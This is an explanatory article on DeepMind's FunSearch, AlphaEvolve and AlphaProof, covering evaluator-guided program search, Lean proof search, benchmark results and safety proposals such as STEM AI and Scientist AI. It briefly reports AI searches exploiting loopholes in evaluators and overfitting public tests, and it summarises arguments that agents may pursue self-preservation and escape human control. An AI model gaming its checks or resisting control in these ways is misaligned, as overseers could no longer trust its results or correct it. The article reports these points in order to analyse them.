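# AI research systems that search against a fixed evaluator: FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, AlphaProof and the question of agency

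## Search against a fixed evaluator: the basic idea

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that search for new algorithms, mathematical constructions and proofs. Each generates a great many attempts at a problem and keeps only those that pass an automatic check, which people choose before the search starts.

FunSearch, released in December 2023, pairs a language model, which writes code, with a second program that scores the code. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used it to beat the best known results on the cap set problem, an old question about how many points fit into a grid with no three on a line (*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, 2023).

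AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. It rewrites whole files of code, whereas FunSearch rewrote a single short function. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) ran it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction for about 75% of them and found a better one for about 20%. They also used it to schedule jobs in Google's data centres more efficiently.

AlphaProof searches for proofs that a computer can check step by step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the strongest school-age mathematicians, it solved three of the six problems. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, equal to a silver medallist's score (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

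### The common shape

People begin by stating a problem and supplying an evaluator, *V*: an automatic procedure that takes a candidate, *p*, and returns a verdict on it. A candidate is one proposed program, construction or proof. The part of the system that generates candidates is the proposer, usually a language model. If *P* stands for everything the proposer could write, the system has one of two tasks:

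- find the *p* in *P* with the highest score *V*(*p*), where *V* returns a number;
- find any *p* in *P* that *V* accepts, where *V* returns yes or no.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve chase a high score. AlphaProof needs a yes.

Searching against a fixed evaluator suits problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as packing for a house move. Finding the packing that uses the fewest boxes is hard because the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with the number of items. Checking a finished packing takes a few minutes, because you only have to confirm that every item is in a box and every lid closes, then count the boxes. One problem FunSearch did well on is a version of this puzzle in which the items arrive one at a time. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) note in *FunSearch* that it turns up in loading containers and allocating computing jobs in data centres.

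One large family of such problems is called NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution to one of these problems in a time that grows at a manageable (polynomial) rate with the problem's size, but most experts believe that no method can find the best solution in polynomial time.

The cap set problem shows how much harder searching can be than checking. The grid has *n* dimensions with three possible values along each, so for *n* = 8 it holds 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 points. Any two points determine the third point on their line. An evaluator can take the set that a candidate program produces, work out the third point for each pair, and reject the set if it contains any of those third points. Otherwise, it returns the number of points in the set. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any that mathematicians then knew in eight dimensions. Checking it means going through 130,816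 pairs, which is trivial for a computer, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the size of the search space at around 3<sup>1,600</sup>.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is also easy to check. It is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs. Anyone can confirm that the new method gives the right product and count its multiplications. The systems differ in how much computing a check can take, though. FunSearch needs each evaluation to finish within about 20 minutes on a single processor, while AlphaEvolve can spend on the order of 100 hours of computing on one candidate.

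A high score doesn't prove that a solution is the best possible. The packing with eleven boxes shows that eleven are enough but leaves open whether ten would do, and the 512-point set shows only that the largest cap set in eight dimensions has at least 512 points. The gap between the proven lower and upper bounds can be large, as it is for the cap set capacity, which measures how fast the largest cap sets grow as dimensions are added. If *c<sub>n</sub>* is the largest size in *n* dimensions, the capacity is the least upper bound of *c<sub>n</sub>*<sup>1/*n*</sup>. FunSearch helped to raise the proven lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202, the biggest gain in 20 years, while the proven upper bound was 2.756. AlphaProof's evaluator gives a stronger result when it accepts a proof, because a correct proof settles its statement for good.

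*V* also makes an unreliable proposer useful. Language models produce plausible falsehoods, so they cannot be treated as authorities on open problems. In FunSearch the model wrote on the order of a million samples, and the evaluators discarded every program that ran too long or gave invalid output. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model made little use of what the problem was about and was instead a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional interesting idea. One good candidate among a million is enough, as long as *V* identifies it. A sceptic can rerun the check without knowing anything about language models. However, the check guarantees only what *V* tests, and a search can also find candidates that exploit errors in *V*.

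The evaluator *V* stays fixed during a search, but people revise it between runs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve users, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that steered the system towards valid solutions.

### How the search gets better

Blind guessing would fail among 3<sup>1,600</sup> possibilities, so each system has to use the evaluator's earlier results. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do this by evolutionary search: they repeatedly alter the better candidates found so far and keep those that score well. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later account of AlphaEvolve, describes this in biological terms, with a language model that "mutates" the better programs and an evaluator, typically the user's own, that acts as the "fitness function". FunSearch's language model is not trained during the search.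 Only the pool of programs improves, and the system takes examples from it to show the model in the next round.

Evolution of this kind needs a *V* that can distinguish a poor attempt from a slightly better one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues placed theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because it was unclear to them how to give an unfinished proof an informative enough score.

AlphaProof gets around this difficulty with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Each step of a proof attempt earns a reward of −1, so a short proof ends with a higher total than a long one. Training adjusts AlphaProof's neural network, the large mathematical function at its core, to propose steps like those that have led to finished proofs and to estimate how many steps an unfinished proof still needs. This estimate guides the search much as a graded score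 guides FunSearch, but AlphaProof learned it instead of getting it from people, and it can be wrong. A wrong estimate wastes computing time but cannot make an invalid proof pass, because a separate check determines whether the proof is valid.

AlphaProof's evaluator comes from Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which people write mathematical statements and proofs as code. Users normally build a proof with tactics, small programs that each advance the argument. However elaborate the tactics are, Lean assembles their results into one complete proof object and passes it to the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks every proof. A mathematician who trusts the kernel can therefore trust a long machine-made proof without trusting the machine that made it. She still has to read the statement and check that it expresses what she meant.

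Lean and the cap set grid are both formal domains, meaning that people have specified their objects and rules fully enough for a computer to check every result. A house move is not a formal domain, because a lid can break a vase as it closes and counting the boxes won't reveal the damage. Novikov and colleagues describe the automatic evaluator as a key advantage of AlphaEvolve but also a limitation, because it puts tasks that need manual experiments out of the system's scope.

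A system's action space is everything it can do. AlphaProof can send Lean a line of text, which Lean tries to run as a tactic. FunSearch's model can write the body of a function, which the evaluators run under time and memory limits. An action space is closed when people have fixed the set of actions and none of them reaches outside the formal domain. A closed action space can still be infinite, since AlphaProof can write any tactic that Lean understands, but each tactic is a move within a proof.

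### Why safety researchers take an interest

AI companies are working towards general agents, which would plan and act on their own across almost all the tasks that people do. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that such agents may come to pursue goals that nobody gave them, including self-preservation, and that people could irreversibly lose control of them. One proposed route to safer advanced AI, which predates the three DeepMind systems, is to build systems that do useful science and have no goals in the wider world.

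*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's inner workings, to ensure that it does not think about anything outside its sandbox. The purpose is to keep it from modelling humans, because without a detailed picture of human behaviour it would be much less able to trick people.

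Bengio and colleagues propose a Scientist AI that consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer to a question is. The system would be trained to explain the world rather than act in it, and it would suggest experiments for humans to carry out when these could decide between theories.

None of the DeepMind systems follows the STEM AI or Scientist AI design. STEM AI limits what a model learns and thinks about, but FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use general-purpose language models from Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini families. AlphaProof comes closer to STEM AI, since its network was first trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text. However, people wrote much of that text, and no transparency tool monitors what the network learns from it. All three systems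 instead restrict what the model's output can affect. Scientist AI's designers want it to have no goals, whereas AlphaProof learns by pursuing a reward.

The three systems therefore bear more on whether a narrow scientific AI would be useful than on whether it would be safe. In 2020, Hubinger listed as an open question how well machine learning would handle difficult problems in science and mathematics compared with other fields. The cap set and Olympiad results partly answer it. His worries about safety remain. A model that considers only its sandbox might still create other models that consider the world outside it. And an AI that cannot think about people cannot help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, so it might speed up the arrival of powerful technology without making that technology safer.

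How much the DeepMind systems can offer to this line of thought depends partly on whether a closed action space makes a system non-agentic. Agency is, roughly, the degree to which a system pursues goals by choosing actions for their effects, though researchers define it in competing ways. It is not obvious that a closed action space rules out agency, because even a program with no outside connection can influence the world through people who read its output and act on it.

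The other question is whether such a system stays safe when it moves to real experiments. Much of the science people hope to get from AI, such as new medicines, offers no formal domain to search in. Somebody has to make the molecule and test it. The evaluator is then a laboratory, with materials, machines and measurement error, and every candidate the system submits causes something to happen outside the computer.

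## How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve evolve programs

FunSearch's language model never writes out a cap set. It writes one short function, and a program around that function uses it to build the set. People write the surrounding program, or skeleton, which stays the same throughout the search. For cap sets the skeleton is greedy, meaning that it takes the best-looking option at each step and never goes back on a choice:

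1. List every point in the grid.
2. Run a function named `priority` on each point to get a number.
3. Sort the points from the highest number to the lowest.
4. Go down the list and add each point to the set, unless it would complete a line with two points already in the set.

FunSearch evolves only the `priority` function. The user supplies a first version, which can be trivial; the one for cap sets returned 0 for every point. Romera-Paredes and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed skeleton may rule out some good programs, but they found that it improves results overall, because the model focuses its attempts on the hardest part of the problem and has fewer chances to break the rest.

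### A worked example in three dimensions

In three dimensions the grid has 27 points (*x*, *y*, *z*), and each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if, in every coordinate, their values add up to a multiple of 3. For example, (0,0,0), (0,1,1) and (0,2,2) lie on a line.

Suppose that `priority` returns 0 for every point and the skeleton goes through the tied points in dictionary order. It takes (0,0,0) and (0,0,1), skips (0,0,2) because that would complete a line, takes (0,1,0) and (0,1,1), and so on. It ends with the 8 points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. No other point fits. Every other point contains at least one 2, and changing its 2s to 0s gives one point of the set while changing them to 1s gives another, and the three lie on a line. (FunSearch's published code goes through ties in reverse order, which produces the mirror image: the 8 points whose coordinates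 are all 1 or 2.)

Now suppose the language model proposes this function instead:

```python
def priority(el, n):
    x, y, z = el
    return 1.0 if z == (x**2 + y**2) % 3 else 0.0
```

It gives high priority to the points where *z* is the remainder when *x*² + *y*² is divided by 3. There are nine, one for each choice of *x* and *y*: (0,0,0), (0,1,1), (0,2,1), (1,0,1), (1,1,2), (1,2,2), (2,0,1), (2,1,2) and (2,2,2). The skeleton takes all nine because no three of them lie on a line.

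Algebra modulo 3 shows why no three of the nine points are on a line. The points of a line are *P*, *P* + *D* and *P* + 2*D* for some step *D* = (*a*, *b*, *c*), so their *z* values add up to a multiple of 3. If all three points were in the set, their *z* values would also add up to 2(*a*² + *b*²), ignoring multiples of 3. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, so this total is a multiple of 3 only if *a* and *b* are both 0. Three different points would then have the same *x* and *y*, but the set has only one point for each pair.

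Nine is the largest possible size for a cap set in three dimensions. The evaluator checks for lines, finds none, and returns the number of points, 9, without doing any of this algebra. It would return 9 for any nine-point cap set, however the program had built it. Because the skeleton skips any point that would complete a line, a bad `priority` function produces a small cap set, not an invalid one.

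### From one function to a million

FunSearch stores every program that runs successfully, along with its score, in a database. To write a prompt, it draws two programs from the database, sorts them by score and pastes them in as `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`. Below them it adds the first line of `priority_v2` but no body. The model completes the code, so it is likely to write a third version that builds on the other two. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two examples worked better than one and that more than two added little.

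The evaluators then run the new function inside the skeleton, often for several values of *n*, and combine the results into one score, such as the mean. The three-dimensional function above would fail such a test because it would crash in four dimensions.

Which two programs go into the prompt matters a good deal. If FunSearch always drew the best ones, the search would soon circle around a single idea. It therefore groups together programs that have the same scores on every input, and draws a group at random with a bias towards high scores. If group *i* has score *s<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

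*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*s<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*/*T*).

The temperature *T* sets the strength of the bias. At *T* = 1, a group that scores 9 is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as a group that scores 8. At *T* = 0.1, it is about 22,000 times as likely. FunSearch lowers *T* as programs accumulate and then resets it, so the search alternates between trying many ideas and refining the best. Within a group, FunSearch favours shorter programs.

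FunSearch also divides its database into separate populations, called islands, that evolve independently. Every four hours, it ranks the islands by their best program's score, deletes all the programs on the worse half, and restarts each of those islands with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This removes populations that have got stuck and gives promising ones more time to evolve.

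FunSearch used Codey, a code-writing model from the PaLM 2 family, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose for speed over quality. They typically ran 15 copies of the process that queries the model, with 150 evaluators on ordinary processors. Generating around a million samples was feasible because each took little compute to write and check.

### What FunSearch found

In dimensions three to seven, FunSearch matched the largest known cap sets. In dimension eight it found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. The old record came from a complicated method of combining cap sets from lower dimensions, which FunSearch was not given. The search was unreliable, as only 4 of 140 runs reached 512.

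FunSearch improved the lower bound on the cap set capacity more reliably, and people contributed more to the result. It searched for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. Every run beat the old lower bound of 2.2180, and the best one reached 2.2184. When the researchers read the best program, they noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that the set did not change when they rotated the coordinates within a group. They then restricted the search to sets with that symmetry. The much smaller search space let them try higher dimensions, which raised the bound to 2.2194 and then to 2.2202.

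They could do this because FunSearch's output was a program. The researchers would have learned little from a list of the 237,984 points in the set behind the final bound, but the code that generates the set is only a few lines long.

For bin packing, the evolved function scores each bin that has room for the next item, and the skeleton puts the item in the bin with the highest score. FunSearch started from "best fit", a standard rule that chooses the fullest bin in which the item still fits. The table shows, as a percentage, how many more bins each method used than a theoretical minimum. Methods that pack items as they arrive generally can't reach that minimum.

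| Test set | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| OR1 (standard benchmark, smallest instances) | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4 (standard benchmark, largest instances) | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull distribution, 5,000 items | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull distribution, 100,000 items | 3.79% | 0.03% |

For the OR benchmarks, FunSearch evolved its rule only on instances as small as those in OR1, yet the rule's lead over best fit grew with instance size. Several of the evolved rules put an item in the fullest bin only if it fills that bin almost completely, and otherwise choose a bin that will have more room left over. This avoids leaving small gaps that no later item will fill. The comparison is with simple, commonly used rules, so it shows a useful improvement on ordinary practice but doesn't show that the evolved rules beat every known method.

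### AlphaEvolve's loop

FunSearch could evolve 10 to 20 lines of Python, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines in any programming language and typically needs only thousands of model samples. FunSearch did not benefit from larger models, but AlphaEvolve improves as its models do. The version that Novikov and colleagues described in 2025 used the faster Gemini 2.0 Flash for most suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

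The user starts with a complete program and marks the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. Everything outside the marks acts as the skeleton. The user also writes an `evaluate` function, which returns one or more scores. Each round then goes as follows:

1. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, along with several others to serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or a research paper.
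3. A language model replies with a diff, a list of edits that each give the exact lines to find and the lines to put in their place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent to make a child program, and the evaluators score it.
5. The child goes into the database with its scores.

Diffs let the model change a few lines of a long program without rewriting the rest. For very short programs, users can have it rewrite the whole block instead.

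In an evaluation cascade, the user orders tests from easy to hard, and a child program moves on to the next test only if it did well enough on the earlier ones. This discards broken programs early, which matters when a full evaluation can take many hours of computing.

AlphaEvolve can also optimise several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved the result even when they cared about only one score. They suggest that programs that do well on different scores tend to be built differently, so including them in prompts leads the model to more varied ideas. A language model can supply some of the scores, for example by grading a program's simplicity. These grades are judgements, so they are less certain than a score computed by counting points.

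AlphaEvolve's database combines islands with an idea from the MAP-Elites algorithm, which keeps the best program of each kind instead of only the best overall. AlphaEvolve can also evolve its prompts. A language model suggests instructions, which the system stores in a separate database and evolves in the same way as the programs.

### Search mode and generalizer mode

Calling a large language model takes far longer than checking a typical mathematical construction. If each call produced only one candidate, a simple program that tries millions of small random changes might do better because it is faster. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, published in November 2025 by a group that includes the mathematician Terence Tao, describes two ways of using AlphaEvolve. One of them, search mode, addresses this problem.

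In search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for the construction. The evaluator gives each program a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and the best construction found so far as a starting point. The program's score is the quality of the best construction it finds in that time. One slow, compute-intensive model call therefore produces a program that searches through perhaps millions of candidates.

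Programs that make big changes do well early in the search, and programs that make fine adjustments do better later. The final construction often comes from a series of specialised programs, so it is hard to explain how the search arrived at it. The construction itself is still an ordinary mathematical object that anyone can study and check.

In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve searches for a single program that works for every size of a problem. It scores each program on many sizes, so a trick that helps with only one adds little to the score. The mode worked best when the prompt included good solutions only for small sizes, which seemed to encourage more fundamental ideas.

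The study's example is the Kakeya problem over finite fields. The setting is a grid with *p* positions along each of three dimensions, where *p* is a prime number and a line that leaves one side comes back on the other. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. For all primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points. For *p* = 5, that is at most 53 of the grid's 125 points. The two largest terms were already in the literature, so the improvement is in the smaller ones.

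No finite number of tests can show that a formula holds for infinitely many primes, so the researchers gave the construction to Deep Think, a Google system that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. They then used AlphaProof to turn its proof into Lean code, which worked in three dimensions. In four and five dimensions AlphaEvolve again improved the smaller terms, but the four-dimensional proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, and people checked the proofs for both cases by hand.

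### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications. Strassen found a way to do it with 7. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix of smaller blocks and applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. Saving a multiplication matters because the entries can themselves be large blocks, which take much more computation to multiply than to add. If two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices are repeatedly split into 4 × 4 grids of blocks, using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at each split reduces the total number of single-number multiplications by about 10%.

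To find the method, AlphaEvolve evolved a standard numerical optimiser, a program that adjusts a list of numbers until they describe a valid way of multiplying matrices. The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. It rounded the entries to the nearest whole or half number so that the final check was exact. The best results came after 15 successive edits, which changed the optimiser's starting values, error measure and settings.

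The evolved optimisers reduced the best known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. For 3 × 3 matrices they matched the existing 23, and nobody knows whether 23 is the minimum.

AlphaTensor, an earlier and more specialised AI system, had already multiplied 4 × 4 matrices using 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications also existed, but they do not work on blocks. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method was the first block method to use fewer than 49 in ordinary arithmetic. It needed complex numbers, which include the square root of −1.

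*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) soon removed that requirement, keeping the 48 multiplications but using only rational coefficients (fractions). It changes the coordinates of AlphaEvolve's method in a way that preserves both the matrix product and the number of multiplications. The paper also mentions that others had announced a similar result earlier, so it is not entirely clear that AlphaEvolve was first. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a more accurate version with the same number of multiplications. Accuracy matters because computers round numbers, and fast methods can make the rounding errors worse.

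### Results across many problems

The larger collections of problems are better evidence of what AlphaEvolve can usually do than the matrix result, which was the most publicised. In the first collection, of over 50 problems, AlphaEvolve started each one from a simple or random construction. It matched but did not improve on the best known result for about 75% of them, though Novikov and colleagues think that many of those results were already the best possible. Several of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. On a problem about uncertainty in Fourier analysis, it lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

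*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems. The system found the best known solution to most of them, improved on it for several, and did worse than published results on others.

The study found that AlphaEvolve did best when the score rose smoothly as a construction improved. In a problem that asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch each other, a score based on the distances between the cylinders made the search faster and more successful than the more obvious count of touching pairs, presumably because the score improves as two cylinders get closer, even before they touch. AlphaEvolve also did well on constructions that were within reach of existing mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find. It is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea, according to the study. In some experiments, AlphaEvolve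 found loopholes in the evaluator instead of real solutions.

Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. The cost of the search depended on the model and on how much ran in parallel. The study compared two models on an inequality about how a function overlaps with a shifted and reflected copy of itself. The cheaper model cost about 15 times less per unit of input and 30 times less per unit of output, but needed about twice as many calls. Running it many times was the cheapest way to beat the published bound and cost a few dollars in total.

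On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Adding occasional calls to a weaker model sometimes worked better than using only the strongest one, possibly because they added variety. Increasing the number of parallel processes from 2 to 20 produced good results sooner but used more model calls in total.

### Where the gains come from

Novikov and colleagues tested how much AlphaEvolve's parts contribute by removing them one at a time on two tasks, matrix multiplication and the touching spheres. In one version they removed evolution, so the model received the same starting program every time. Every removal made the results worse.

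In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether two much simpler systems could do as well. The first gives the model the same request many times and keeps the best answer. The second generates a batch of programs, puts a random selection of those that ran without errors into the next prompt, and repeats. Neither uses the central idea of evolutionary search, which is to select programs by score during the search.

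These methods were compared with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, because AlphaEvolve's code is not public. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine problems from AlphaEvolve's list. Repeating the same request matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the batch method did so on six. The batch method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because the experiments were expensive, so luck may explain some of the differences.

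These results conflict less with AlphaEvolve's own tests than they appear to. On the touching spheres problem, one of the two tasks where Novikov and colleagues found that evolution helped, both simple methods reached 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. Gideoni and colleagues point out that models tend to build an arrangement from scratch on this problem instead of extending a known one, so methods that improve a solution step by step should have an advantage. AlphaEvolve probably also had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts. Evolution may well be essential for some hard problems and add little on many others.

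CodeEvolve, a rival open-source system (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported scores on five of nine problems but did clearly worse on two inequalities. With a fairly small, openly available model, it beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on two circle-packing problems, at about a tenth of the cost of using leading commercial models. Assumpção and colleagues credit the way the system's components work together, because removing components made it worse. This is consistent with Gideoni and colleagues, since a complicated system can depend on all its parts and still do no better than a simple one.

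A run's final score shows little about how the search reached it. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues recorded every program in 121 runs of four open-source systems on mathematical problems and programming contests. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the model added were exact copies of lines an earlier edit had deleted. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but edits that added an outside software library, made the program more efficient or changed its overall structure were more likely to raise the score.

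They also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only the numbers in them, using a standard automatic method and 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final best program. On these problems, the later part of the search was mostly an inefficient way of tuning numbers. The runs lasted only 100 rounds and none used AlphaEvolve, so longer searches may behave differently. On the programming contests, two of the four systems often produced programs that improved on the public tests but not on the hidden ones.

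In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, a public imitation of AlphaEvolve, to study Zarankiewicz numbers. Here, these are the largest number of 1s that fit in a grid of 0s and 1s without any three rows and three columns crossing only at 1s. The search cost less than $30 per grid size. They determined three values exactly, because their grids reached upper limits that other mathematicians had already proved. They also gave lower bounds for 41 more grid sizes, for which, to their knowledge, nobody had published explicit lower bounds before. On seven grid sizes where the answer was already known, the system reached it four times.

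Of the seven programs that produced the three new exact values and the four known ones, two did little more than print a finished grid. Three others repeatedly removed 1s from a grid and put them back in better places. To help the search, the evaluator was designed to reward valid grids and also give partial credit for a second, invalid grid that broke the rule less often than expected for its number of 1s.

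Other researchers have changed what they ask the model to write. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) builds the search around basin-hopping, a long-established method that repeatedly disturbs a good solution, then improves it again. Its premise is that models struggle to write effective optimisation code from scratch, so changing the request may help more than refining the evolutionary loop.

The clearest evidence for this comes from the uncertainty problem, where AlphaEvolve lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve and their two simple methods on the same version of the problem, all three also reached 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem to make it easier to optimise and to allow a wider range of functions. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

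## How AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus search for proofs

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve can score a candidate only once it is complete. AlphaProof can work in smaller steps, because Lean shows what is left to prove after every line of a proof. Proving a theorem in Lean therefore resembles a single-player game, and much of AlphaProof's method comes from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play.

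### A proof as a series of moves

To apply reinforcement learning, Hubert and colleagues describe Lean in terms of states and actions. The state consists of the hypotheses the prover may use and the goals it still has to prove. An action is a tactic, and if the tactic runs, Lean returns the new state. The attempt succeeds when no goals remain and the kernel accepts the finished proof, and it fails if the computing budget runs out first.

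A very short theorem, for example, is that for any statements *P* and *Q*, if "*P* and *Q*" is true, then "*Q* and *P*" is true. In Lean, ∧ means "and" and → means "implies".

```lean
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro P Q h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

| Action | Hypothesis available | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | for all *P* and *Q*, *P* ∧ *Q* → *Q* ∧ *P* |
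| `intro P Q h` | `h`: *P* ∧ *Q* | *Q* ∧ *P* |
| `constructor` | `h`: *P* ∧ *Q* | *Q*, and separately *P* |
| `exact h.right` | `h`: *P* ∧ *Q* | *P* |
| `exact h.left` | `h`: *P* ∧ *Q* | none |

The first tactic assumes that *P* ∧ *Q* holds and names the assumption `h`. The second splits the goal into its two halves, and the last two each prove one half using the matching half of `h`. If the prover had tried `exact h.left` on the goal *Q*, Lean would have returned an error, because `h.left` proves *P*.

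The proof object here amounts to a function that takes a proof of "*P* and *Q*" and returns its two halves in the opposite order. Lean treats a statement as a type, like "whole number", and a proof as an object of that type, so the kernel only has to confirm that the object has the right type.

Hubert and colleagues also prove the theorem in two tactics, `intro P Q h` and `simp [h]`. The second uses `h` to simplify the goal until nothing is left to prove. AlphaProof's reward of −1 per tactic favours this version, which totals −2. The longer proof has four tactics but totals −3, because AlphaProof counts only the longest branch when a goal splits. Hubert and colleagues point out that counting the longest branch, rather than adding up all the branches, encourages the system to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

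The prover may also try to disprove a statement, in which case the environment replaces the goal with its negation and the search continues as before.

Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, which closes any goal without proving it. People use it to mark gaps in an unfinished proof. AlphaProof's environment rejects any tactic that relies on `sorry`. When the search finishes, the standard version of Lean rechecks the whole file, and a further check confirms that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three commonly accepted axioms.

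### The proof network and the tree search

AlphaProof's proposer is its proof network, a model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). It reads the current state as text and produces the tactics to try and the estimate of how many more the proof needs.

The system arranges the states it has reached in a tree, with the original theorem at the root and one branch for each tactic tried. Each round of the search has three stages:

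1. Starting from the root, the search follows promising tactics until it comes to a state that it has not yet explored.
2. The network proposes six tactics for that state. Lean runs them all, and the search discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state.
3. The network's estimate for the state travels back up the path and updates the estimates there.

In the first stage, the search picks the tactic *a* in state *s* that has the highest value of

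*Q*(*s*,*a*) + *c*(*s*) · π(*a*|*s*)<sup>1/τ</sup> · √(Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *N*(*s*,*b*)) / (*N*(*s*,*a*) + 1).

*Q* estimates how close the tactic brings the proof to completion. If an estimated *T* tactics remain, then *Q* = 0.99<sup>*T*−1</sup>, so *Q* is 1 for one remaining tactic, 0.91 for ten and 0.61 for fifty. The rest of the formula is a bonus for tactics that the search has rarely tried. *N* counts visits, π is the probability the network assigned to the tactic, and *c* sets the size of the bonus.

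In the settings that Hubert and colleagues published alongside the article, the factor *c* is about 0.002 when the search first visits a state and about 0.27 after 1,000 visits. The search therefore mostly follows its estimates at first and explores more widely only from states it has already visited many times. The temperature τ is 200, which almost cancels the network's preferences. A tactic with a probability of 50% gets a weight of 0.997 in the bonus, and a tactic with a probability of 0.1% gets 0.966. The network influences the search mainly by deciding which tactics enter the tree. Six tactics may not be enough for an important state, so the network proposes six more after about 2,150 visits.

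Most states need only one tactic that works, but a state that has split into several goals needs a proof of every goal. In AlphaProof, such a state is called an AND node. In the short proof above, `constructor` creates one, with the goals *Q* and *P*. The search works first on the unproved goal that looks hardest and uses that goal's estimate for the whole node. The proof fails if any goal can't be proved, so it makes sense to find out early whether the hardest one can be.

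AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole proof attempt because it has no opponent and can return to any earlier state, whereas AlphaZero has to commit to a move before its opponent replies.

Much of the reasoning can happen inside the tactics. One of the published proofs solves a problem from the 2020 Olympiad, which gives four positive numbers *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* that add up to 1 and asks for a proof that

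(*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*) · *a<sup>a</sup>b<sup>b</sup>c<sup>c</sup>d<sup>d</sup>* < 1.

AlphaProof's proof has two steps. The first uses a known inequality between two kinds of average to show that *a<sup>a</sup>b<sup>b</sup>c<sup>c</sup>d<sup>d</sup>* is at most *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*². The second gives several hints to a standard Lean tactic that combines inequalities automatically. A reader would learn little about why the hints work, but the kernel accepts the result.

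### Learning from 80 million statements

After its first training on code and mathematical text, the proof network learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. To improve further, it needed practice. A chess program can start every practice game from the same position, but a theorem prover needs a new statement for each attempt, and people had written far too few in Lean.

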